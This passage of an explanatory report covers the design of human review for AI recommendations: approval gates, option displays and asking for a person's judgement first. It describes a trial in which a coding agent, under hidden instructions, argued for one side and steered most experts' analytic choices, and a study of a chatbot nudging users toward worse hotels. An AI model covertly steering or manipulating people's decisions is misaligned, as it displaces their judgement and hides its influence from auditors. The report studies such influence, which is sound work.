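Frequent interruptions also lose their effect through *habituation*. Clinicians who see constant alerts may respond less to all of them, including the important ones, according to *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*. Security prompts seem to have the same problem, since testers in Anthropic's Claude Code experiment rejected fewer dangerous commands later in a session.

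Override rates alone are poor evidence of habituation. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, but it adds that many alerts aren't clinically relevant. A doctor is right to dismiss an irrelevant alert, but the next one may look the same and be important. Making alerts harder to dismiss would slow the doctor down without helping them tell the two apart, so an office should first remove the alerts that rarely matter.

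### A path for emergencies

Gates are designed on the assumption that waiting does little harm, which will be false in a few cases. At the benefits office, reviewing the 300 highest-stakes recommendations prevents losses of about £16,000 a week. Suppose three of those claimants are so close to eviction that waiting costs them £6,000 each, because they can't appeal until a decision has been made. The hold then does £18,000 of damage, more than the review prevents, so the office would do better without it. Fast-tracking only those three cases would avoid that damage and still prevent most of the £16,000 in losses.

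The Philadelphia hospitals had a way to bypass their alert, but four patients still waited. An emergency bypass that depends on reaching a particular person works only when that person answers. The office needs a duty manager with a deputy, and it should test the bypass at the times when emergencies are hardest to handle, such as Friday evening.

An emergency route will attract ordinary cases if it saves work. The best protection is to limit it to smaller, temporary actions. A manager might release a week's money or hold a single payment, but not award or end a claim. The full case would then go back through the gate for the usual check. Using the emergency route would take more work in total than waiting, so a caseworker with a long queue would gain nothing from it. Asking for a reason at the time is less useful, since people can learn to label ordinary cases "urgent".

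Someone who didn't use the path should review every use on the next working day, and the office should count the uses each week. If real emergencies average one a week and occur independently, four or more will happen in only about one week in 50, so four uses in a week is a good reason to investigate. The manager may find that staff are avoiding the gate, or that the emergencies are real and the gate is too slow. If the gate is too slow, stricter rules would make things worse, and the office needs more reviewers or fewer gated decisions.

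### Written reasons, second approvers and delays

Designers often strengthen a gate by adding something to it. Passi and Singh argue that agents need "deliberate points of friction", but that friction in the wrong places will overwhelm people. Every addition also uses time that the office could spend on other cases, so designers should have to justify each one.

Written reasons are useful to a claimant who appeals and to a court that wants to know who decided what. They have to be required for approvals as well as refusals, because otherwise approving will be less work and caseworkers will be pushed towards it. The office already allows 2 minutes per case for the record, and another minute would reduce the number of cases it can review from 300 to 277. Neither Strom's trial nor the experiment with pilots tested whether writing a reason makes people notice more errors, and a caseworker can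 easily write one after copying the machine's answer. One line naming the fact that decided the case takes little time to write and at least gives an auditor something to check.

*A second approver* catches more errors in the cases both people check, but leaves less time to review others. If each person independently catches 80% of errors, two catch 96%. A second check of the office's 60 stopped payments would take another 600 minutes a week, enough to review 50 refusals. If the 10 serious errors are spread evenly over the 300 gated cases, the second check would catch 0.3 more errors among the stopped payments, but the office would miss 1.3 that it would have caught by reviewing those refusals. The second approver would therefore be worthwhile only if a wrong stop did more than four times as much harm as a wrong refusal.

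Even that is optimistic, because it assumes the second person works without seeing the first one's answer. Otherwise each may rely on the other. More people can also make it less clear who is deciding, as when an officer gave an order to prepare and, because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order resulted in a shot.

*A forced delay* helps if new information can arrive while people wait. The British inquiry concluded that if the Patriot crew had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Similarly, a benefits office can send a letter and wait five working days before it stops a payment, so that the claimant can point out a mistake. This takes no reviewing time and costs at most a week's extra benefit. Graying out the "approve" button for 30 seconds brings in no new information, and a busy caseworker will probably spend the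 time on something else. Either kind of delay could harm someone who urgently needs money or medicine.

### A gate for stopping a payment

Suppose the software recommends ending a claimant's housing payment of £180 a week because tax records show a wage above the limit. The wage could belong to someone else with a similar name, or to a job that has already ended. A complete specification for this case might look like this:

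| Part of the gate | What the office builds |
|---|---|
| Hold | The payment system keeps paying. It rejects any stop instruction that lacks a caseworker's recorded approval. |
| Evidence | The screen shows the claim form, the tax record, recent payslips, and every other benefit that would change. The caseworker phones the claimant if the documents disagree. |
| Person | One named caseworker decides. A named deputy covers absences. |
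| Answers | "Stop the payment", "keep paying" and "ask for a document" each take one click and one line naming the deciding fact. The screen preselects none of them. |
| Silence | After five working days the case moves to the deputy, and after ten to the manager. The payment continues and the log shows "undecided". |
| Record | The log keeps the caseworker's name, the time, the answer, the deciding fact and the documents the caseworker opened. |
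| Scope | The approval covers this claimant, this payment and one stop date. It lapses if any of them changes or if the claimant sends new information. |
| Action | The office sends a letter and waits five working days. The payment system checks that the approval still matches, then stops this payment and nothing outside the approved list. |
| Emergency | If a thief may have redirected the payment to another account, the duty manager can hold one payment for two working days and give the claimant money by another route the same day. The hold then ends by itself. A different manager reviews it on the next working day. |
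| Staff time | Each case takes 12 minutes. Sixty cases a week take 12 hours. |

A case answered "Ask for a document" stays with the same caseworker until they choose one of the other two answers, so that asking for a document doesn't become an easy way to clear the queue.

Before using the gate on real claimants, the office should try to stop a test payment without a valid choice. Someone could leave the case unanswered for three weeks, press Enter repeatedly on the approval screen, send a stop instruction straight from the recommendation software, or approve the stop and then change its date. The payment should continue in all four tests.

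## Presenting options instead of a recommendation

A gate ensures that someone answers, but not that they consider more than one answer. If the screen reads "Stop the payment?", a caseworker can say yes after reading only those three words. Besides requiring an answer, an office can change what the screen shows.

Take the housing payment of £180 a week again, where the wage in the tax records may be out of date or someone else's. The software could present the case in three ways:

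| Form | What the caseworker sees | What the caseworker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | "Stop the payment. Tax records show a wage above the limit." | Find a reason to disagree |
| Ranked list | 1. Stop the payment. 2. Ask for a payslip. 3. Keep paying. | Decide whether the second or third course is better than the first |
| Option display | The same three courses, unranked, with evidence for and against each | Compare the courses and pick one |

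A single recommendation is the quickest format to read, but a caseworker who doubts it has to look elsewhere for evidence against it. A ranked list includes other options but still marks one as best, so someone in a hurry can treat it as a single recommendation.

The full option display might look like this:

| Course | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Keep paying | The latest bank statement shows no wage. | If the claimant does have the job, the office will have to recover the overpayment. |
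| Ask for a payslip and keep paying meanwhile | A payslip or a letter from the employer would show whether the job has ended. | Each week of waiting may cost £180. |
| Stop the payment | The name and date of birth on the tax record match the claimant's. | A wrong stop could put the claimant behind on rent. |

The table lists the courses of action from mildest to most severe in every case, so their order doesn't indicate which one suits this case. Someone who reads the table will probably notice that asking for a payslip takes little effort. But the table takes longer to read than a recommendation, and a caseworker can still pick the same row every time without reading it.

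### Status displays and command displays

Aviation researchers have compared similar designs for decades. A *status display* shows the situation, while a *command display* shows the operator what to do.

Crocoll and Coury (1990) had people identify aircraft in an air defence task, using an aid that was sometimes wrong. The aid gave some people information about each aircraft's status, some a recommended identification, and some both. All three kinds of help were useful when the aid was right. When it was wrong, performance dropped least among people who had only the status information.

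Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested two displays meant to help pilots handle ice on aircraft. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can call for nearly opposite responses, so a wrong diagnosis is dangerous. In the experiment, 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine pilots had a status display, nine had a command display and nine had no aid. Both displays helped when the information was correct. When it was wrong, pilots with a display did worse than those with no aid, especially with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Nine pilots per group is too few to estimate the size of the difference between the displays, but its direction agrees with Crocoll and Coury's result.

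The status display did not protect pilots from errors in the status itself, and an option display has the same weakness. If the tax office has confused two people with the same name and date of birth, the "match" in the last row is misleading, and a better layout won't reveal that.

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to replan flights around bad weather, using one of three versions of a planning tool. The first let pilots sketch routes and showed the consequences. The second also searched for routes that met conditions the pilot set. The third proposed a route of its own as soon as the problem appeared. A ready-made route saves the pilot a search, which is useful if the computer has modelled the weather well. But in a scenario where it had not, the immediate proposal led some pilots to accept a poor route without exploring the alternatives much.

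The tool that let the pilot decide what to search for was a compromise, because the computer still did most of the work.

### Evaluative AI

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposed a similar approach for decision support in general, called *evaluative AI*. Miller asks readers to imagine two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are planning, gives evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you suggest. Most decision software resembles Bluster, and Miller wants more of it to resemble Prudence.

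Miller argues that experts facing a difficult decision usually think of a few plausible answers, then look for evidence for and against each. A recommendation interrupts this by fixing their attention on a single answer. Explaining the recommendation doesn't help much, because it leads people to examine the software's reasoning when they should be examining the patient or the claim. Miller also cites experiments in which many people paid little attention to such explanations. An evaluative tool would instead supply evidence about whichever answer the person is considering.

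When Miller described the two friends at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. People may prefer something different at work, however. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that decision makers may prefer simple recommendations.

One way to produce the evidence is to calculate how strongly each fact supports each answer. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use a measure called *weight of evidence*. For a hypothesis *h* and a fact *x*, it is:

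log [ *P*(*x* given *h*) / *P*(*x* given not *h*) ]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. If the facts are independent under each hypothesis, you can add their weights.

In the housing case, let *h* be "the claimant has this job now". The figures here are invented:

| Fact | Probability if the claimant has the job | Probability if not | Ratio | Weight (natural log) |
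|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and date of birth match | 95% | 38% | 2.5 | +0.9 |
| No wage on the bank statement | 9% | 90% | 0.1 | −2.3 |

The total is −1.4, which counts against the job. Le and colleagues also let an expert reduce the weight of a fact when the calculated weight is too high. In their example, a doctor ignores dense hair in a picture of a patient's skin. Similarly, a caseworker who knows that the claimant's wages go into a partner's account could ignore the bank statement, which would raise the total to +0.9.

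Weights of evidence don't include how common each explanation was to begin with. Suppose the claimant really has the job in 95% of such tax records, which is odds of 19 to 1. The two facts multiply these odds by 2.5 × 0.1 = 0.25, which lowers them to 4.75 to 1, or a probability of about 83%. The claimant therefore probably has the job, even though the evidence counts against it. An option display should show the starting odds too, and make clear that stopping the payment at once would be wrong for about one such claimant in six.

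Le and colleagues tested the approach on house prices. Participants saw six features of a house and judged whether its price was low, medium or high. One group saw the software's prediction and the evidence for it, another saw only that evidence, and a third saw the evidence on all three price levels but no prediction. The third group made the most accurate decisions. Its decisions matched the software's wrong predictions less often than the first group's did, but they also matched the correct predictions slightly less often.

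However, a later paper, *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), found no significant improvement in decisions. Participants made little use of the evidence and seemed to think much like people using ordinary decision software. The reason may be that they had to ask for the evidence, while Le and colleagues displayed it to everyone. If so, an office should show the case against each option on the screen instead of putting it behind a button.

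*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared five designs with 290 people in Britain, who judged whether a text contained a theme. The designs ranged from no help, through recommendations with various additions, to evidence without a recommendation. The experiment separately measured how well people distinguished texts with the theme from those without it, and how readily they reported a theme. As the title indicates, designs with equal performance can differ in bias. An office that compares two screens only on accuracy could miss that one makes caseworkers more inclined to stop payments.

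Developers can build such displays. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working tool that shows evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses. It is less clear that these displays improve workplace decisions. The house price test used members of the public. Miller recommends evaluative AI only for fairly infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, when someone has time to explore, which rules out two caseworkers with 300 cases a week.

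Professionals already treat some recommendations as sets of options. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) watched 24 intensive care clinicians use an AI system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system recommended one of 25 treatments, each combining one of five levels of fluids with one of five doses of drugs that raise blood pressure. Clinicians often followed one part of a recommendation and rejected or postponed the other. A screen with only "accept" and "reject" would have prevented this, so splitting a recommendation into its parts may be an easy improvement.

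### Who writes the list

In the house price experiment, people who saw evidence on every option relied more on that evidence than on their own background knowledge. That is good if the evidence is sound and complete, but whoever composes the display can still steer the decision without recommending anything.

Suppose the system in the housing case offers three options: stop the payment, stop it and recover last month's money, or refer the claimant for a fraud investigation. A careful caseworker would probably choose the mildest and stop the payment. The log would record a free choice among three options, although the system never offered the option of asking for a payslip.

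The order and wording of the options also affect the choice. A caseworker in a hurry may pick the first option. Three short reasons for stopping a payment may look stronger than one good reason for continuing it, and "wage above the limit" sounds more certain than "a wage that may belong to this claimant".

A briefing from the Royal Australian Air Force warns that AI can filter options before commanders decide, leaving them to approve outcomes they never truly examined. This problem is different from automation bias. People compare the options on the screen better when they have more time, better training and an easy way to refuse, but these measures do much less to reveal an option that was filtered out. Rejecting the whole list may not help either, unless the person thinks of the missing option on their own.

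This argument can go too far, because every list leaves something out. A caseworker couldn't read a list of every lawful option, there are endless possible routes around a storm, and a missile crew may have no time to compare options at all. A list is therefore better judged by how often it omits the option an informed person would have chosen than by whether it is complete.

The office can measure how often the software's list leaves out the best option. Each month, an experienced caseworker could read 40 past files without seeing the list and write down the best course in each. If the list had omitted that course in four of them, the office would have reason to think that the software was deciding about a tenth of its cases by leaving out the best option. The display should also offer "something else" as an answer that takes no more effort to choose than the others. Few people may use it,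 so it can't replace the monthly test.

A named manager at the office should also be responsible for the list and approve each change to it, as they would a change to the rules, because adding or removing a course of action affects every later case of that kind.

### Anthropic's trial of agents that lean

Software that works alongside a person for an hour can shape a decision without presenting a list of options. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) notes that people usually assume an expert who hands work to an AI agent still makes the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, tested this assumption in a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of interventions.

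The participants worked for a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and recommend whether to expand or end it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4% but hadn't defined productivity. Participants faced four choices, each with two defensible options, and any one of these choices could move the estimate by several percentage points. Without the participants' knowledge, a virtual coin toss decided which option the agent would tend to favour in each choice (its *lean*).

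The agent was Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial, explains that the agent had hidden instructions to argue for its assigned side. It also had to stay honest, not alter the data, and change its view if the data clearly contradicted it.

A Chinese article, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), gives the result for each choice:

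| Choice | The two options | Participants who followed the lean |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally, or larger producers count more | 90% |
| Method | Compare changes over time, or compare farms directly and adjust for their differences | 82% |
| Coverage | Farms that enrolled, or all members | 81% |

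Overall, participants followed the agent's lean 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Herdagdelen and colleagues also report that the lean changed the probability of choosing an option by 72 percentage points. These figures are consistent, because if the lean determined 72% of choices and had no effect on the other 28%, half of that 28% would still match the lean by chance, for a total of 72% + 14% = 86%.

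In 38 instances, participants had taken a side before the agent gave its view. 新智元 reports that they switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% when it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the material and writing a plan, then dropped parts of it when the agent argued for something else.

The agent's lean had less direct effect on the final recommendation. When the agent favoured expansion, 54% of participants recommended it, compared with 36% when the agent opposed it. Herdagdelen and colleagues put the effect at 17 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.069). But the final recommendation depended heavily on the estimate, which depended on the four earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the leans on those choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing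 the more common answer. With so few participants, the 82% needs confirmation, but it makes sense that someone who controls the earlier choices has considerable control over the recommendation.

Afterwards, participants explained their choices without rereading their conversations with the agent. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, but 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who had followed every lean were about as confident in that recommendation (71 out of 100) as those who had resisted at least one (73).

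People can misreport what influenced them even when no AI is involved. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated the asking prices of houses. The prices swayed estate agents as much as they swayed students, but the students admitted it, while the estate agents largely denied it. An auditor therefore shouldn't rely on asking reviewers whether they made up their own minds.

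### How much the trial proves

The participants may have had good reasons to agree, since the agent made honest arguments and being persuaded by them is an ordinary part of taking advice. But because of the coin toss, an option's merits can't explain why people chose it. Had the coin landed the other way, most participants would have made the opposite choice, presumably for equally good reasons. According to KIberblick, the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option. In 39% of the decisions, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

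The trial covered one task with synthetic data, and its participants knew the methods but not farming. Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had started. Most importantly, the researchers had told the agent to take a side. An ordinary agent might mention its preference less often or defend it less firmly, so 86% is a poor estimate of how often people follow AI in normal work.

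Ordinary agents also have preferences. In a separate check, the agent was assigned no lean and still chose the same five options in 91% of runs. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports the researchers' concern that many teams using one model could produce a false consensus. Matching reports may look like independent confirmations even though the same agent made the same choices in each.

The trial also contained no wrong answers to catch, so it can't show that participants would have accepted a serious mistake, and following the agent didn't necessarily make any single report worse. In the earlier Claude Code experiment, approving a dangerous command was clearly an error, whereas participants here lost influence over choices they could legitimately have made either way. Whether this matters depends on why someone hired them. A cooperative that only wanted a competent estimate may have lost nothing,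 but one that asked for an expert's independent judgement got little of it.

### Rules for an AI assistant

The trial suggests four rules for assistants that make recommendations or carry out work.

An assistant should tell the user when a choice is theirs to make because the evidence doesn't settle it and the answer depends on their aims. In the trial, before writing code that defined productivity, the assistant should have told the analyst that the board hadn't defined it.

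An assistant that presented options for every small choice would soon interrupt people as often as permission prompts do. It can first check which choices matter. Four choices with two options each give 2⁴ = 16 possible analyses, and the assistant could run them all. If the estimated gain stayed above 4% however the farms were weighted, a note in the report would be enough. If the choice of productivity measure determined whether the service passed the board's threshold, the assistant should stop and ask which measure to use.

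An assistant that prefers one option should say so and give its reason. "I would use yield per hectare because the cost records look incomplete" lets the analyst check the records, while "The standard approach is yield per hectare" presents a preference as a fact. The assistant should also say why a competent person might disagree, for example because farmers care about profit as well as harvests. It can't always know where its preference comes from, so it shouldn't invent a reason when it has none.

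If the assistant considered five options and shows three, it should list the other two in one line, with its reasons for dropping them. This takes little effort and lets the user restore one. It won't reveal options the assistant never considered, so the office would still need its monthly test.

When someone has read the options and asks "Which would you choose?", the assistant should plainly recommend one. Repeating the pros and cons would be evasive, and it could hide a preference that the assistant will act on anyway.

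In *AI advice and expert judgment*, Turner (2026) thinks users can get some of this behaviour now by asking for it in the file of standing instructions that a coding agent reads. The agent would state its analytical choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Before signing an analysis, Turner would also want to know how its conclusions might change under the alternatives.

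The trial did not test any of these rules. People might follow the agent's lean just as often when it is disclosed, particularly if they have no view of their own. Disclosure would at least let an auditor see which choices the agent had influenced, which the participants' own explanations mostly did not show.

Two AI companies have published standards that cover part of this. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant, be wary of promoting its own views, and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. One reason it gives is that a model talks to so many people that its nudges could affect a whole society. It also treats giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid an assistant to steer users toward an agenda of its own, including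 through selective emphasis or omission. They also expect the assistant to voice concerns about a user's plan but leave the final decision to the user.

Both texts thus support disclosing a lean and oppose evasiveness or concealment. OpenAI's wording describes the problem in the trial more exactly, since the agent told no lies but, in the researchers' words, was "making the case for only one option". However, a habit of preferring yield per hectare is hardly an "agenda", and Anthropic's request for balance covers it more naturally, but only if the model identifies the choice of statistical measure as open to disagreement. An organisation that buys an assistant should test this with its own tasks, because a general promise of balance does little to predict how the assistant will handle a specific case such as a missing payslip.

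### When a plain recommendation is better

Leaving out a good recommendation can lead to more mistakes. Suppose each case has one right answer, and *r* is the share of recommendations that are right, *f* the false rejection rate and *c* the catch rate. If caseworkers who reject a wrong recommendation always find the right answer, the share of correct decisions is:

*r*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *r*)*c*

With a false rejection rate of 3%, this gives:

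| Recommendations that are right | Correct decisions if caseworkers catch 80% of errors | Correct decisions if they catch 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 96.5% | 95.3% |
| 80% | 93.6% | 85.6% |

Switching to an option display reduces errors only if caseworkers exceed these figures. When the software is right 97% of the time, they would need to be right in more than 95% of cases, even if they had been poor at catching its mistakes. They are much more likely to succeed when the software is right 80% of the time. The calculation doesn't apply to choices like those in Anthropic's trial, where both options were defensible.

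People can also ignore information that comes without a recommendation. Sivaraman and colleagues note that medical tools that highlight part of an image or show similar past cases avoid prescribing a treatment but are easier to disregard, which may reduce their benefit. In an emergency, a doctor may need a direct instruction such as "give fluids now" because there is no time to read a table.

In Anthropic's trial, 50 analysts used the agent and another 11 chose to do the task without AI, according to 新智元. Six of the 11 made a serious error in method or code, compared with three of the 50, and their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65. The group of 11 is small, and because these analysts chose to work without AI, they may have differed from the others in skill or in how they approached the task. The comparison still makes it risky to assume that experts would do better if they simply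 stopped using the agent. An agent could keep checking the code while leaving the open choices to the analyst.

Reading the options also takes time away from other cases. Suppose an option display raises the review time for each of the benefits office's 60 weekly stopped payments from 12 minutes to 15. Those reviews would take 900 of the 3,600 available minutes, leaving time to review 225 refusals instead of 240. If one case in 30 contains a serious error, the 15 unreviewed refusals would contain an average of 0.5 serious errors a week, and the 60 stopped payments would contain two.

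If caseworkers catch 80% of errors with a single recommendation, skipping those refusals lets 0.4 more errors through. The new display could make up for this only by raising the catch rate for stopped payments to 100%, so it wouldn't be worth the time. If they catch only 40%, skipping the refusals lets 0.2 more errors through, and raising the catch rate for stopped payments to 50% would make up for it. The office therefore needs to know what share of errors its caseworkers catch now before it can tell whether the new display would help.

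## Asking for the person's judgement before showing the machine's

An option display removes the recommendation, but the caseworker still starts from what the software has prepared. The office could instead keep the recommendation and show it later. For the housing payment of £180 a week, this would take four steps:

1. The screen shows the claim form, the tax record and the payslips, without a recommendation.
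2. The caseworker records a provisional answer and how sure they are of it, such as "keep paying, 70%".
3. The system locks that answer, then shows the software's answer and its evidence.
4. The caseworker confirms or changes the provisional answer, and the log keeps both versions.

The main reason to ask for the person's judgement first is *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A caseworker who has already read the machine's recommendation to stop a payment may search the file for reasons to stop it. Asking the caseworker to answer before seeing the recommendation means they have to base their judgement on the file alone.

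In milder versions, the software can hold back its answer for half a minute or show it only on request. It can also ask questions instead of answering, like the "reflection machine" described by Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* Researchers call all these methods *cognitive forcing* because they interrupt quick, habitual thinking at the moment of decision. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where it takes forms such as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

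Storing both answers also shows what the software changed. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, distinguish mistakes and successes that happen because of an AI from those that would have happened anyway. In their invented example of cancer screening, a hospital notices 80% of the cases in which a doctor missed a cancer because of the AI, since missed cancers lead to reviews, but only 1% of the cases in which a doctor found one because of the AI. The hospital might then give up a tool that helps its patients. If it stored each doctor's first answer, it could count both kinds of case. The count would be approximate, because people may try less hard on a first answer when they know they will see the machine's answer afterward.

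### The meal experiment

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, introduced cognitive forcing to research on AI advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals online and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

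When the AI was wrong, participants chose as follows:

| Design | Right ingredient | The AI's wrong ingredient | Another wrong ingredient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 64% | 27% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 48% | 26% |

Without AI, people found the right ingredient in 49% of these meals. Showing the suggestion immediately lowered that by 41 percentage points, and forcing recovered 19 of those points.

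Over all the meals, forcing made almost no difference to accuracy (57%, compared with 56%). People in the forcing designs caught more bad advice but used less of the good advice, and these figures imply that they did slightly worse when the AI was right (roughly 67%, compared with 72%).

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people answer first over having them wait 30 seconds. That wait came before the suggestion appeared, when people had only the meal to look at, whereas a grayed-out "approve" button delays people after they have seen the suggestion.

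People who trusted and liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. On average, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64), but the differences in trust and preference were not significant.

Buçinca and colleagues also used a short questionnaire to group participants by how much they enjoy mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped both groups find the right ingredient. Among people who enjoy effort, it also significantly increased the share who found the ingredient and chose the best replacement, from 2% to 11%. Among the others, that share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. An office that adopts the procedure may therefore help its most careful caseworkers most.

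### Tests with professionals

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the procedure on 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, and eight had to record their own first. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%. For findings that needed urgent care, the gap narrowed to two percentage points (67% and 65%), perhaps because the radiologists looked harder at those anyway.

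Judging first didn't take longer, as both groups spent about 190 seconds per image on average. But those who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 first answers after seeing the AI's. Where their answer conflicted with the AI's, they changed it about 5% of the time, although the AI was more accurate than they were. Holmberg and colleagues warn in a position paper that people who answer first are anchored on their own answer and have to make sense of the machine's afterwards.

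The radiologists who judged first were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. For urgent findings that they saw and the AI did not, they asked 9% of the time, compared with 22% in the other group. These percentages are imprecise because some radiologists never asked.

Doctors were more willing to revise their judgements in a larger trial. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 doctors to use an AI either before or after making their own assessment of written cases. The doctors who judged first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's answer. Those who used the AI from the start scored 85% overall, which was not significantly higher than 82%, but they did score significantly higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, by almost 9 points. The AI alone scored close to 90%, so doctors could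 generally improve their scores by following it.

Because Everett and colleagues had the doctors' first answers, they could see what the AI changed. Scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

The trial also revealed a design fault. Doctors pasted their own answers into the AI along with the case, and it was instructed to analyse the case independently first. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it was given them, but only 3% when it was not. Its agreement was therefore weak confirmation that the doctor was right. A benefits office should have the software store its answer before the caseworker enters one, or keep the caseworker's answer hidden from it.

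### The heart-sound study

A randomised study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 tested what happens when an AI gets worse during use. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) reports that 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. In the final block, the researchers also deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues.

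One group formed its own view before seeing the AI's answer. Neely reports that this did not improve performance. In the final block, that group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. The AI was always wrong in that block, so every correct answer required disagreeing with it, which judging first should make easier.

Neely gives no margin of error for the 13-point gap, and with 48 physicians in total, some of it may be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that judging first didn't help than that it did harm. Neely adds that the study covered one skill in a laboratory, that 38% of the physicians were still in training, and that the AI failed much more abruptly than most systems do in practice.

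Few of the physicians noticed the change. Only 12.5% mentioned unprompted that the AI had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly. Stored first answers could help here even if they don't change anyone's decision. Suppose the benefits office's caseworkers are right 90% of the time on their first answer and the software 97%. If each case has two possible answers and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree in this share of cases:

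0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.03 = 87.6%

The caseworkers and the software agree on 263 of the 300 cases decided each week. If an update cut the software's accuracy to 80%, agreement would fall to 74%, or 222 cases. A manager could see the drop within a week without knowing which answers were right.

### Why the results differ

Judging first can only help people who have some relevant knowledge. In the meal experiment, people working alone found the right ingredient in about half of the cases the AI got wrong, so hiding its suggestion kept it from overriding what they already knew. In the heart-sound study, the mismatched cues may have made the physicians' first judgements unreliable. If they had only two answers to choose from, an AI that was always wrong would have agreed with every mistaken first answer, and nothing would have prompted those physicians to look again. This is a guess, but it would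 explain how judging first could backfire.

The machine's error rate matters too. Let *e* be the share of its answers that are wrong, *G* the gain in people's accuracy on those cases from judging first, and *L* the loss on the cases where the machine is right. Judging first raises overall accuracy if:

*eG* > (1 − *e*)*L*, or equivalently *e* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

Two of the experiments give rough values. The figures for X-rays cover only the findings on which experts should rarely disagree.

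| Experiment | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Accuracy when the AI was right | Error rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals (Buçinca and colleagues) | 8% rose to 27% | 72% fell to 67% | 21% |
| X-rays (Fogliato and colleagues) | 62% rose to 66% | 96% fell to 94% | 33% |

The meal AI was wrong 25% of the time, just above its break-even point, which fits the tiny overall gain. The X-ray AI was wrong on only about 6% of all findings, and the radiologists who judged first were slightly less accurate overall. The differences are small and uncertain, particularly for the X-rays, but they suggest that judging first usually lowers accuracy when the software is very good.

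If letting a wrong recommendation through does ten times as much harm as overturning a correct one, the break-even error rate, using the figures from the meal experiment, falls from 21% to about 2.6%. In the benefits office, one in 30 of the stopped payments and refusals (3.3%) contains a serious error, so judging first might just be worthwhile there.

The studies also differed in what people saw after they disagreed with the machine. The radiologists saw only the AI's yes-or-no answers and its confidence, and mostly kept their own answers. The doctors in the diagnosis trial usually saw a comparison of the two assessments with criticisms of each, and had to say whether they were revising their answer. This may be why they changed their minds more often, though their task and AI were also different.

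*AI Watchdog* (2026) reports an experiment that separates the effect of new information from that of extra reflection. Its 150 participants used a chatbot that tried to steer their choices, for example towards a hotel with a lower rating and a higher price. Without help, they followed 72% of its recommendations. A warning at the moment of manipulation cut this to 54%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, they followed 63%, which was not significantly different from either figure, so the reply had no detectable benefit. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Vejandla and colleagues in which cognitive forcing failed to counter a biased AI in decisions about mental health emergencies.

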